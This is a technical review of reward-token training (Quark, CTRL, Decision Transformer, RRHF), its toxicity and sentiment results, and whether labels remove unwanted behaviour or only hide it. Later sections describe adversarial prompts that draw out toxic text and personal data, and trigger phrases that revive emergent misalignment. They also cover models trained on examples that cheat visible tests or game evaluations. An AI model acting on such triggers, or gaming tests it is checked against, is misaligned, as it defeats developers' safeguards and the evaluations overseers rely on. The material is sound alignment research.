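Reward tokens derive from control codes, which Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) used in *CTRL* to steer a language model with 1.63 billion parameters. They trained it on 140 gigabytes of text and put a code before each passage to indicate its source, such as Wikipedia, a horror forum or Amazon reviews. The model learned $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of a text $x$ given its code $c$. From the same prompt, "A knife", it wrote a product review when given one code and a scene with a screaming woman when given another.

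Some of these codes were already close to reward tokens. Reviews came with the customer's star rating, so a user could ask for a review with a rating of 5.0 or 1.0. In Keskar and colleagues' examples, the high rating produced praise for a hair product and the low one a complaint about a flimsy phone case. But the ratings reflect how satisfied the customer was, not how well the review was written. The codes also came from the structure of existing data and kept their meaning throughout training, whereas Quark assigns its tokens by reward and reassigns them in every round.

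The idea of asking for a high reward comes from *Decision Transformer* (2021). Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a GPT-style network on records of Atari games and simulated robots, in which each action was paired with the total reward still to come. To make the network play well, they entered a high total and let it predict the actions. After each move, they subtracted the reward it had just earned from that total.

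In one test of the Decision Transformer, a player has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and open a door. The training data were 10,000 episodes of random moves, and random play succeeds only 3.1% of the time. A network that imitated all the episodes succeeded 1.6% of the time. The Decision Transformer, trained on the same episodes with their rewards attached, succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for a high reward. Random data was enough because the reward labels separated the rare successes from the failures.

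Imitating only the successful episodes worked just as well, at 95.1%. Chen, Lu and colleagues found that whether training on failures helps depends on how much data there is. On the robot tasks, where data were plentiful, imitating only the best 10% did about as well as the Decision Transformer. On Atari they used 1% of the available records, and the best 10% of those was too little to learn from. In the game Breakout, imitating the best 10% scored 28.5 and imitating everything scored 138.9, where 100 is the score of a professional player. The Decision Transformer averaged 267.5, although its runs varied widely. Even records of bad play contain useful information about how the game works, and Quark uses bad texts in a similar way to keep its language fluent.

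Unlike the Decision Transformer, Quark keeps adding new samples instead of learning from a fixed set of records, and it treats a whole continuation as one action with one reward. The reward token therefore stays the same throughout the continuation.

### One ranking for all prompts

Quark sorts the whole pool of responses together instead of sorting each prompt's responses separately, so the reward token partly labels the prompt. Suppose a harmless prompt has three continuations with rewards of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and a provocative prompt has three with rewards of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10. With $K=2$, the upper half contains only continuations of the harmless prompt. In the first round, the policy is therefore never trained on the provocative prompt with the best token, which is the combination it will be given after training.

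The policy can't learn much about the tokens from either of these prompts alone. The harmless prompt always comes with the best token and the provocative one always comes with the other token, so the token adds no information to the prompt. The same is true of every prompt in the first round, when the algorithm uses only one continuation per prompt. The policy has to learn what the best token means from patterns across thousands of prompts, such as two similar prompts where one happened to get a rude continuation and the other a polite one.

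Later rounds may fix this. When the policy samples again, it puts the best token in front of the provocative prompt too. If it has learned from other prompts that this token goes with polite text, some of the new continuations will score higher. Suppose the new continuations of the harmless prompt score 0.995, 0.985 and 0.96, and those of the provocative prompt score 0.975, 0.80 and 0.50:

| | Best token | Lower token |
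|---|---|---|
| First round | Harmless: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | Provocative: 0.60, 0.40, 0.10 |
| Second round | Harmless: 0.995, 0.99, 0.985, 0.98, 0.97; provocative: 0.975 | Harmless: 0.96; provocative: 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 |

Both prompts now appear with both tokens, so the policy can learn how a good continuation of each differs from a worse one. But Quark doesn't guarantee that every prompt will appear with both. The provocative prompt's continuation that scored 0.80 is a big improvement on 0.60 and still trains with the lower token. As the pool fills with better texts, the standard for the best token rises, so a prompt that rarely gets very high scores may keep falling short of it.

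Sorting each prompt's continuations separately would solve this problem, but the best token would then go to a text with a reward of 0.60, while a text with a reward of 0.97 would get the worst token. Asking for the best token would no longer mean asking for harmless text. RRHF avoids the new problem because it compares responses only within a prompt and uses no label that must mean the same thing across prompts.

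On average, the tokens acquired their intended meaning. When Lu and colleagues generated text with each of the five tokens, toxicity fell steadily from the worst token to the best at every stage of training. It also fell over time for every token, even the worst. The best token may still not help on some prompts, which averages wouldn't show. The main toxicity test provides little evidence about such prompts because it used only non-toxic ones.

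### Toxic text

For this experiment, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large with five quantiles. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. The reward came from Perspective, a Google service that estimates whether a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. A reward of 1 meant harmless and 0 meant toxic.

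The tests followed the set-up of *DExperts* (2021), an earlier method for the same task. Each model wrote 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts. Perspective scored the toxicity of each continuation, and any score above 0.5 counted as toxic. "Any toxic" is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity, where lower is better, comes from a larger version of GPT-2.

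| Method | Average of the worst score | Any toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |

DAPT takes the supervised approach that Quark was meant to improve on, training GPT-2 further on non-toxic text. GeDi and DExperts leave GPT-2 unchanged and use additional models to adjust its word probabilities during generation. *DExperts* reports that this makes generation two to three times slower, whereas Quark adds a single token to the prompt.

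Quark cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 52% to 3.5%. If all prompts were equally risky, about one continuation in 35 would be toxic before training and one in 700 after it. The text stayed nearly as fluent as GPT-2's, and the share of distinct two-word sequences fell only from 0.85 to 0.80. On prompts for short stories, which Quark had not trained on, the chance fell from 61% to 1.8%, while PPO reduced it to 4.8%.

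Quark's lead over PPO on the main test is small. Quark produced at least one toxic text on about 350 of the 10,000 prompts, and PPO on about 440. That gap is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test prompts, but another training run of either method might have given a different result. Lu and colleagues lacked the computing power to repeat their runs often enough to calculate error bars.

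Human raters saw no difference in toxicity between Quark and PPO on these prompts. Comparing pairs of continuations of 100 prompts, they judged Quark's less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. DAPT also tied with Quark at 12% each, although Perspective scored DAPT's text as far more toxic. Against the original GPT-2, raters favoured Quark by 21% to 7%. Most continuations are harmless whichever model writes them, so it is hard to detect differences between two methods that both produce little toxic text with a test of this size. The raters did find Quark more fluent than PPO, by 28% to 18%, and on the story prompts they judged it less toxic than PPO by 15% to 8%.

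Their judgement matters because Perspective supplied the reward and also scored the result. If Perspective misses some kind of insult, training doesn't discourage it and the test doesn't count it. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the service and criticise this kind of circular evaluation.

The scores in the table also come from different times. Lu and colleagues queried Perspective between January and May 2022, but copied the results for all the other methods except PPO, including the original GPT-2, from the DExperts experiments. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, showed how risky it is to compare scores from different times. When they rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts texts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell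 from 21,744 to 11,676, because Google had retrained Perspective in the meantime. The toxicity score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02.

For another detoxified model, Pozzobon and colleagues found that the average worst score dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, again on unchanged text. A shift like that could explain part of Quark's lead over DExperts, but not a fall from 52% to 3.5%. The comparison with PPO is more reliable because Lu and colleagues ran PPO themselves.

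Nobody can now repeat the original measurement exactly, because Perspective's users can't use older versions. The service will close after December 31, 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, a notice from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but these can't be used as a reward for new ones.

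### Unwanted sentiment

The second task was to make GPT-2 large continue negative openings in a positive tone. A separate experiment tested the reverse. The set-up was much the same, with 85,000 training prompts from web pages and five quantiles. The reward was the output of DistilBERT, a small language model that others had trained to classify sentiment. The table gives the percentage of continuations that this model classified as positive.

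| Method | Aim positive: negative prompts | Aim positive: neutral prompts | Aim negative: positive prompts | Aim negative: neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.00 | 50.02 | 99.08 | 50.02 |
| CTRL | 18.88 | 61.81 | 79.05 | 37.63 |
| DExperts | 36.42 | 94.46 | 35.99 | 3.77 |
| PPO | 43.13 | 94.10 | 32.22 | 3.65 |
| Quark | 46.55 | 95.00 | 27.50 | 2.75 |

Quark did best in every column, though its lead over PPO was again modest. After neutral prompts, the three strongest methods all reached the desired sentiment about 95% of the time or more. After negative prompts, even Quark did so less than half the time. Sorting across prompts could contribute to this, because continuations of a negative prompt will seldom reach the top quantile at first. But PPO doesn't use quantiles and did slightly worse, so the prompts themselves probably cause most of the difficulty.

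Control codes alone were much less effective. CTRL learned its codes from existing text and was never trained on its own output, while Quark and PPO were trained on their own samples, scored by the classifier.

Here human raters, like the classifier, ranked Quark ahead of PPO. When the goal was positive text, they judged Quark's output more positive in 16% of comparisons and PPO's in 6%. When the goal was negative text, they judged Quark's output more negative in 37% and PPO's in 21%. Quark's perplexity was 14.5 when the goal was positive text, compared with 15.2 for PPO, 25.8 for DExperts and 11.4 for the original model.

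### Repetition

Language models of GPT-2's generation often get stuck in loops, especially with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Lu and colleagues give an example from the smallest GPT-2 after ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia. The model continued an officer's biography with a promotion to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 to 1963.

The reward for this task was the product of three shares, which are the proportions of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are not repeats. If half the sequences of each length are repeats, the reward is $0.5^3$, or 0.125. Half of the training samples came from greedy decoding and half from random sampling, so that the pool contained both repetitive and varied text. Training used eight quantiles and took about 600 GPU hours.

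The main rival was unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty whenever the model gives a high probability to a token that it should avoid, such as one that has already appeared:

$$-\log\big(1 - \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

If the model gives such a token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3. If the probability is 0.1, the penalty is only 0.1, and it falls to zero as the probability does. This avoids the problem with simply flipping the sign of the SFT loss.

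In the table, "Repeats" is the percentage of two-token sequences that had already appeared in the text. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, where 1 is the best score. Human raters gave the overall marks on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Repeats | Reward | MAUVE | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.21 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.96 |
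| Unlikelihood | 24.12 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Quark | 39.89 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 2.77 |
| Quark with unlikelihood | 18.76 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 3.87 |

Unlikelihood training alone reduced repetition more than Quark alone did, and it also scored better with the raters. This is probably because it penalises the repeated token directly, while Quark has only one score for the whole text and has to learn which words lowered it. Reward tokens are most useful for problems that can't be written as a loss on individual tokens, such as toxicity.

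The combination got by far the highest rating, 3.87, close to the 4.07 that raters gave the real Wikipedia text. Raters agreed with one another only moderately, but the combination's lead of 0.87 over unlikelihood alone is large on a five-point scale. The two methods are easy to combine because Quark's update is a supervised loss, and unlikelihood can be added to it as another term.

The model learned to produce varied text because the reward measured variety, but less repetitive text isn't necessarily more sensible. In the combined model's version of the biography, the officer holds a post until his death in 1953 but marries in 1963.

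### What each part contributes

Lu and colleagues changed parts of Quark one at a time on the toxicity task and tested each version on a separate set of prompts. In the table, "Distinct pairs" is the number of different two-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Samples come from | Trains on | Any toxic | Perplexity | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with the best token | All quantiles | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
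| Policy with random tokens | All quantiles | 0.109 | 12.40 | 0.80 |
| Original GPT-2 | All quantiles | 0.183 | 12.53 | 0.78 |
| Policy with the best token | Best quantile only | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| Policy without tokens | Best quantile only | 0.146 | 14.19 | 0.73 |

Sampling with the best token greatly reduces toxicity. When all samples came from the original GPT-2, the best quantile was only the top fifth of what GPT-2 already wrote. This version, which is close to the Decision Transformer's offline training, left a toxic text among the 25 for 18.3% of prompts. Sampling from the policy with random tokens reduced that to 10.9%, and sampling with the best token reduced it to 3.5%. RRHF gained much less from fresh samples, but it ran for only three rounds and had a vaguer goal than avoiding insults.

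With the number of updates fixed, sampling more often also made the text less toxic and more varied. As sampling became more frequent, perplexity first improved and then got worse, perhaps because a larger pool of samples prevents overfitting until optimizing for reward starts to reduce fluency.

Training on the best quantile alone gave the lowest toxicity, 1.4%, but nearly halved the variety of two-word sequences and raised perplexity from 12.72 to 21.92. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to the few texts in that quantile. Some of the low toxicity may also come from the reduced variety, because 25 similar continuations offer fewer separate chances for a toxic one. Training on the other four quantiles as well apparently keeps the model's language varied, while their tokens keep most of the toxic content from being associated with the best token. The model may still be able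 to produce that content, since it was trained on it under the lower tokens.

The version without tokens is harder to interpret. It sampled from the plain policy, trained on the best quantile and still produced a toxic text for 14.6% of prompts. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the tokens are useful. But when a model trains only on the best quantile, every prompt has the same token in front of it, so the token carries no information about reward. The last two rows of the table therefore describe almost the same procedure, yet their results differ tenfold. Lu and colleagues don't explain why, and the two runs may have differed in some other way. The comparison between the best token and random tokens during sampling is better evidence, because there the token selects one kind of text over another.

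The number of quantiles determines how selective the best token is. With two quantiles, it marks the top half of the pool, with five the top 20%, and with ten the top 10%. Lu and colleagues tried two to ten quantiles and found that using more lowered toxicity but made the text slightly less fluent, as the policy moved further from the original model.

The KL penalty made little difference. With the exact penalty, 3.5% of prompts led to a toxic text and perplexity was 12.72, compared with 3.1% and 13.29 with no penalty. Estimating the penalty from single tokens gave 3.8% and 13.86, worse than no penalty on both measures, which Lu and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimate. Differences this small could also be due to chance. The penalty was light anyway, with $\beta$ at 0.05, and Quark has another safeguard because the policy mostly imitates text that it or the original model wrote.

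## Does a reward token remove a behaviour or only make it conditional?

A reward token mostly makes a behaviour conditional, although Lu and colleagues describe Quark as a way to "unlearn" unwanted behaviour. Quark trains the policy to write its worst text after the lowest token and its best text after the highest, so the policy can still write both. How much this matters depends on who supplies the token and whether anything else can trigger the bad text. Most of the evidence comes from other methods that put labels on bad training text.

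### How a label sorts behaviour

Suppose a developer puts a "good" or "bad" token in front of every training text, according to a scorer. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets this kind of training as an application of Bayes' rule. After the good token, the model learns to produce a text $y$ with probability

$$p(y \mid \text{good}) \propto p(y)\,p(\text{good} \mid y)$$

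Suppose 90% of all texts get the good token. One kind of insult makes up 0.1% of the texts, and the scorer wrongly labels 2% of these insults as good. After the good token, the insult's share falls to 0.001 × 0.02 / 0.9, or about 0.002%. After the bad token, it rises to 0.001 × 0.98 / 0.1, or 0.98%, almost ten times its original share. The average over the two tokens, weighted by their original proportions, is still 0.1%. The model can still produce the insult, but it now does so mainly after the bad token.

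The chance of a bad text therefore depends on two things, the token $c$ in front of it and what the model writes after that token:

$$\pi(\text{bad} \mid x) = \sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(\text{bad} \mid x, c)$$

A developer who always supplies the good token controls which token the model receives. Removing the behaviour would mean making it less likely with every token, and with any other input that could take a token's place.

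Quark may also remove a little of the behaviour, since toxicity fell over time even in text generated after the worst token, but this could happen without any forgetting. Quark's pool keeps the samples from every round, so after ten equal rounds, the worst fifth of the pool holds as much text as two rounds. If later rounds are much cleaner, that fifth has to include a lot of fairly harmless early text, and the worst token comes to label milder text.

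### Erasing the low-reward tokens

Lu and colleagues suggest that developers who publish a model trained with Quark erase the low-reward tokens' vectors from its embedding table as a safeguard. The model looks up a token's vector whenever the token appears in the input, so erasing these vectors prevents users from requesting low-reward text by token. In GPT-2 large, with five quantiles, that means deleting four vectors of 1,280 numbers each from a model with 774 million parameters.

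Lu and colleagues acknowledge that erasing the low tokens "doesn't fully mitigate undesirable behavior". They expect erasure to make the behaviour rarer, because the tokens correlate strongly with the rewards of the text that follows, but they did not test this. Erasure also can't improve text that the model writes after the best token, because the low tokens play no part in producing it. On the main test, 3.5% of prompts still led Quark to produce a toxic continuation, and erasure would not change that figure.

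Erasing the low-reward token protects only against deliberate requests for toxic text, and only if nothing else a user types has a similar effect. The weights that made the model respond to that token with toxic text remain. A phrase that puts the model into a similar internal state could trigger the same behaviour, and so could a prompt with no reward token, a kind of input absent from Quark's training.

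### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test of this kind of labelling. They trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of text or code. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, not reveal personal information such as email addresses, and write Python that follows the standard style guide. Automatic tools scored each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a token in front of it marking it as good or bad. Labelling sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents.

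They call this method conditional training and compare it with four alternatives. One filtered out the worst documents, one lowered the probability of bad text, and two gave higher-scoring text more weight. Conditional training had the best overall trade-off between avoiding bad text and staying close to GPT-3, their measure of general ability. On the toxicity task, the average score of the model's text was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Filtering was also effective and did better on code style, but it reduced general ability more on the personal information and code tasks. These results support Quark's choice to keep bad text in training.

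The model in this experiment learned to predict the tokens along with the rest of the text, so after finishing a sentence it could write a bad token and follow it with a bad sentence. To prevent this, Korbak and colleagues started each text with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero during generation. For ordinary text they also blocked further good tokens, while for code they let the model write good tokens and deleted them afterwards. Quark doesn't need this because its token appears only once, in front of the prompt.

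The models could still produce bad text with the good token in place and the bad one blocked. Over ten rounds, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT write prompts intended to draw out bad text, with the most successful prompts from each round serving as examples for the next. The average score of the responses, where higher is worse, kept rising with no clear sign of levelling off. Conditional training still helped a great deal on toxicity, where the most effective prompt led to an average score of 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the conditional one.

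The conditional model also produced much less personal information on average, but its worst case was worse. The most effective prompt against it drew out 0.058 personal details per character, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model. That prompt was a list of email addresses, which the model presumably continued.

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn unwanted behaviour first and unlearn it later, which is closer to what Quark attempts. They trained models on ordinary text for the first half or nine-tenths of pretraining, then switched to labelled text. On personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with labels from the start, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for only the last tenth. After one round of adversarial prompts, a model that had received its labels late already scored as badly as the fully labelled model did after ten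 rounds.

These results suggest that early labels work better, but the models with late labels also saw far fewer of them. Adding new tokens to a trained model made its results worse for about the first 100 million tokens of training, nearly a third of the shorter run. Quark also keeps labelling new samples from the model, while Korbak and colleagues used existing text throughout. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Quark would have worked better during pretraining.

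### Labelling bad behaviour in plain English

In 2025, two groups found they were working on the same idea and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. It uses an ordinary sentence as the label. The developer fine-tunes the model on prompts that include an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves the instruction out afterwards.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never answered other questions in Spanish when the instruction was absent, but it still often wrote in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half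 had the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. They trained models on insecure code, answers that game an evaluation, and unusual tastes in art and music. Each time, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour. The models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, which this instruction doesn't describe.

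Tan and colleagues think the instruction works because it makes the bad examples less surprising. The SFT gradient supports this. The gradient that raises a training token's score is $1 - \pi(v)$, where $\pi(v)$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the gradient is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish has raised that probability to 0.9, the gradient is only 0.1, so training puts much less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

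A meaningless label can't help in this way. In the insecure code test, adding a nonsense string to the prompt did not prevent the wider misbehaviour, and neither did a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaw in the code. Quark's reward tokens also start out meaningless, so the model has to learn what they mean from the contrast between better and worse texts.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, tested smaller models in four settings. The training data taught the models to write code that passed only the visible test, to judge restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned ambiance, to agree with users about maths, and to write persuasive but abusive replies on Reddit. A suitable instruction reduced the unwanted behaviour in every setting and largely preserved the useful skill. In the coding test, with two of the four instructions,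 the model solved more problems than before training, even though every training example cheated.

Instructions that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better, with correlations of 0.90 for the reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both maths and the coding test on Mixtral, an instruction-tuned model. Small changes in wording could still matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery in maths, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, perhaps because the model stops interpreting the instruction as it did at first.

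Unlike Quark, inoculation prompting needs no score for each example, because a developer can put the same instruction in front of every one. But it has the same weakness, and the label is easier to find. Tan and colleagues could bring the unwanted traits back fairly easily with related prompts. In the models trained on insecure code, a short statement about the code they write brought back the wider misbehaviour, even though the statement didn't ask for misbehaviour and had not appeared in training. The paper gives this prompt as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another.

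The second version could plausibly act as a trigger. Later work by Dubiński and colleagues found that sentences shaped like the training instruction can trigger misbehaviour even when they mean the opposite, so a label evidently also affects how the model responds to inputs that only look like it.

Inoculation doesn't always make a model more willing to misbehave on request. Wichers and colleagues found that it did in two of six models. When asked to be mean, the inoculated Reddit model was less abusive than the uninoculated one.

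### A label that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the English instruction with a new token and delete it after training. Theirs is the closest available test of the erasure that Lu and colleagues proposed. The method has three steps:

1. Give the token a meaning. With the rest of the model frozen, they train only the new token's vectors, using about a thousand pairs of answers to the same request, one with the unwanted trait and one without. The model answers questions such as which of two answers has more of the trait that the token names.
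2. Fine-tune the model. The new token is the whole system prompt for each bad example, and clean examples without the token make up the other half of the data.
3. Delete the token's vectors before anyone uses the model. Users can type a string that looks like the token, but the model reads it as ordinary characters.

They tested this on three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the bad examples gave reckless advice about extreme sports but also included historical background, which the model was supposed to learn. Leakage is the average danger of the model's advice, scored from 0 to 1, under a range of system prompts that contain no request for dangerous advice. Retention is the percentage of answers that include the historical background. The trigger rate is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions when a user types the English instruction or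 something close to it.

Each cell gives the results for Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, in that order:

| Training | Trigger rate (%) | Leakage | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 54.2 / 38.7 / 1.7 | 0.89 / 0.77 / 0.43 | 89.7 / 94.5 / 49.5 |
| English label | 43.9 / 28.7 / 13.9 | 0.29 / 0.19 / 0.42 | 19.3 / 14.3 / 25.8 |
| English label and clean examples | 27.9 / 14.6 / 7.2 | 0.13 / 0.11 / 0.21 | 96.7 / 85.8 / 58.7 |
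| Learned token and clean examples | 0.1 / 5.6 / 1.0 | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.22 | 98.5 / 89.2 / 48.8 |

With the English label alone, the model tied both the historical background and the dangerous advice to the label, so it dropped both when the label was absent. Adding clean examples without the label made a big difference because they taught the model which trait to keep. With the same clean examples, the learned token leaked about as much as the English label, but it nearly eliminated the trigger on Qwen and greatly reduced it on the other two models.

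Deleting the token hid the dangerous advice without removing it from the model. When Africa and Holmes restored the token's vectors, the danger score rose to between 0.52 and 0.55 above that of the model before fine-tuning. Searching harder for prompts also recovered part of the trait on Gemma and OLMo, though not on Qwen. Hiding a behaviour this way could be useful if a developer wants to keep a sensitive skill for trusted users.

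Erasure worked much less well without the first step. In one version, the new token started with a copy of the vectors for the word "thing". On Qwen, typing "thing" then raised the danger score by 0.47, almost as much as the 0.52 from the token itself. In another version, the token had random vectors, and typing a single letter raised the score by 0.27. The bad behaviour had become tied to a broad range of inputs around the token, many of which users could type.

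The same problem could affect Quark, whose reward tokens also start without a meaning. But Quark trains the tokens' vectors together with the whole model and uses several contrasting tokens, while Africa and Holmes kept the vectors fixed during fine-tuning. Quark's tokens could therefore be easier or harder to imitate. To find out, someone would have to erase them from a trained Quark model and test it.

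A hidden label also doesn't help with a trait that appears without a label. In a maths test, Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers 29.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 27.4% with the learned token and 17.7% with an English label and clean examples. Typed text couldn't imitate the learned token in this test either, but that didn't help because the model agreed with wrong answers even without the token. The method also failed to prevent harassment in the Reddit setting.

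For comparison, Africa and Holmes tested GRAFT, a method meant to delete the behaviour itself. GRAFT adds two small sets of parameters to the model. Bad examples update only one of them, and the developer deletes that set after training. On the sports task, GRAFT reduced leakage to 0.08 on Qwen and Gemma and 0.11 on OLMo, lower than any of the labelling methods. But the bad examples also contained the historical background, so deleting the parameters removed some of that too. Gemma included it in 12.7% of its answers after GRAFT, compared with 89.2% with the learned token.

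### When the label is a warning

Labels may help a model separate good text from bad, but *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) found that warnings in the training data did not. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on code with security flaws. One version of the data presented the code as normal, and another added warnings such as "DO NOT USE". He then asked the models for code to handle databases, files and logins.

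| Training data | Outputs with flawed code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Flawed code, no warning | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with a warning | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of flaws, no code | 33.3% |
| Unrelated mentions of security flaws | 23.3% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% |

The difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is not statistically significant, but the test was probably small. All six percentages are multiples of one-thirtieth, which would fit 30 outputs per model. In that case, the two models wrote flawed code 23 and 25 times, and the sample could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit from the warning, though the warning clearly didn't bring the rate close to 16.7%.

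The apparent contradiction with the work on reward tokens comes from a difference in how the warning was used. Enkhbayar had put the warning in the text that the model learned to write, so the model wrote it in every output, followed by the flawed code that usually came after it. This is like letting a Quark model generate its own reward token and finding that it always generates the lowest one. The experiment measured what the model writes after the warning, and shows little about what it would write without it.

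Korbak and colleagues also made their labels part of the text, but they blocked the bad token during generation. Enkhbayar didn't block the warning, so we don't know whether blocking it would have led to secure code. It's also unclear how well the model could have learned the contrast. The training data included clean code, but if the requests for database or login code mostly came with flawed answers, the model would have learned to answer such requests with a warning and a flaw.

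In the successful experiments, by contrast, the model could use the label to separate the two kinds of text. Quark and conditional training use consistent tokens for both good and bad text. Inoculation prompting can work without good examples if the model already understands the instruction. When the label has no meaning of its own, good examples can give it some. Across the sports and finance tests, the untrained copy of "thing" leaked 0.152 on average with clean examples, not much more than the learned token's 0.129.

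Some behaviours needed a more meaningful label than the untrained token. On a coding test that rewarded cheating, OLMo cheated in 65.6% of unlabelled cases after training with the untrained token, compared with 5.6% after training with the learned one. All these methods also depend on what the developer asks for at generation. Training with good and bad tokens gives no protection if the model supplies the bad token itself.

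### Whether a ranking loss removes more

RRHF lowers the probability of a bad response relative to better ones for the same prompt, and the change applies whenever someone uses that prompt. It has no reward token that a user could remove or imitate, which rules out the most obvious way to ask for bad text. But this doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to write it.

In the running example, RRHF's ranking loss lowered the average log-probability of the worst response, D, from −1.0 per token to −1.3. If D is 20 tokens long, it is now about 400 times less likely than before. But D is still far more likely than gibberish, with a total log-probability of −26 compared with about −207 for 20 random tokens from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000, and the ranking loss has already stopped lowering its probability. RRHF also compares responses only for its training prompts, so a different prompt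 could make something like D likely again.

Yuan and colleagues did not look for such prompts. The nearest evidence comes from Korbak and colleagues' pretraining experiments with the unlikelihood loss, which, like RRHF, lowers the probability of bad text without using a reward token. On toxicity, this loss resisted adversarial prompts better than any other method. The most effective prompt produced an average toxicity score of 0.008, compared with 0.16 for conditional training. But the model became much worse at predicting the last word of a passage, a simple test of language understanding. On personal information, the unlikelihood loss resisted adversarial prompts less well than any other method that used feedback.

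Unlikelihood training is harsher than RRHF in that it penalises every token of a bad text, however the alternatives score. RRHF would probably damage the model's general ability less, but it would also leave bad responses more likely. To find out whether RRHF or Quark has removed a behaviour, a developer would have to test the trained model with unfamiliar prompts. For Quark, the developer would also have to test it with the low-reward tokens, with those tokens' vectors erased, and with no reward token.

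## Given the same samples and rewards, what does each method learn?

If RRHF and Quark start from the same model, samples and rewards, then in the ideal case Quark trains the policy to reproduce the best fifth of what the model already writes, while RRHF trains it to write roughly the best of several attempts. These targets are more similar than you would expect from their losses, and they can be identical when there are few samples per prompt.

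### What the best token comes to mean

Quark minimises the ordinary SFT loss on labelled text. For a given prompt and token, that loss is lowest when the policy's distribution matches the distribution of the samples that carry the token. With enough data and a perfect fit, the policy therefore learns $p(y \mid x, \text{best})$, which Bayes' rule expands as in Korbak's account of good and bad labels:

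$$p(y \mid x, \text{best}) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{best} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{best} \mid x)}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the chance that the sampling model generates $y$, and $p(\text{best} \mid x, y)$ is the chance that $y$ receives the best token. The denominator is the share of the prompt's samples that receive that token.

If the scorer always gives the same text the same reward, a response either earns the token or doesn't. Conditioning then removes every response below the cut-off and scales up the rest by one common factor. With five quantiles and a pool that holds only one prompt's samples, that factor is 5. The surviving responses are spread evenly between the 80th and 100th percentiles of the original samples, so their mean percentile is 0.90. Each is five times as likely as before, which puts the new policy at a KL divergence of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, from the sampling model. (A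 nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

Conditioning on the best reward token rules out responses without that token and scales up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor, so the odds between the remaining responses don't change. In the running example, with responses of 20 tokens, the model starts out about 400 times more likely to write B than A, although A has the higher reward. If the best token marks both, the policy is still about 400 times more likely to write B. RRHF's ranking loss penalizes that order, and the five training steps shown earlier made A nearly three times as likely as B.

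### Best-of-n as a target for RRHF

RRHF has no equally simple formula, because many different policies bring its ranking loss to zero. The cross-entropy term narrows down these policies. If the candidates were always $n$ fresh samples from one model, the policy with the lowest cross-entropy would reproduce best-of-n sampling. Yuan and colleagues found that their trained models earned about as much reward as the best candidates, so best-of-n is a reasonable approximation of what RRHF learns.

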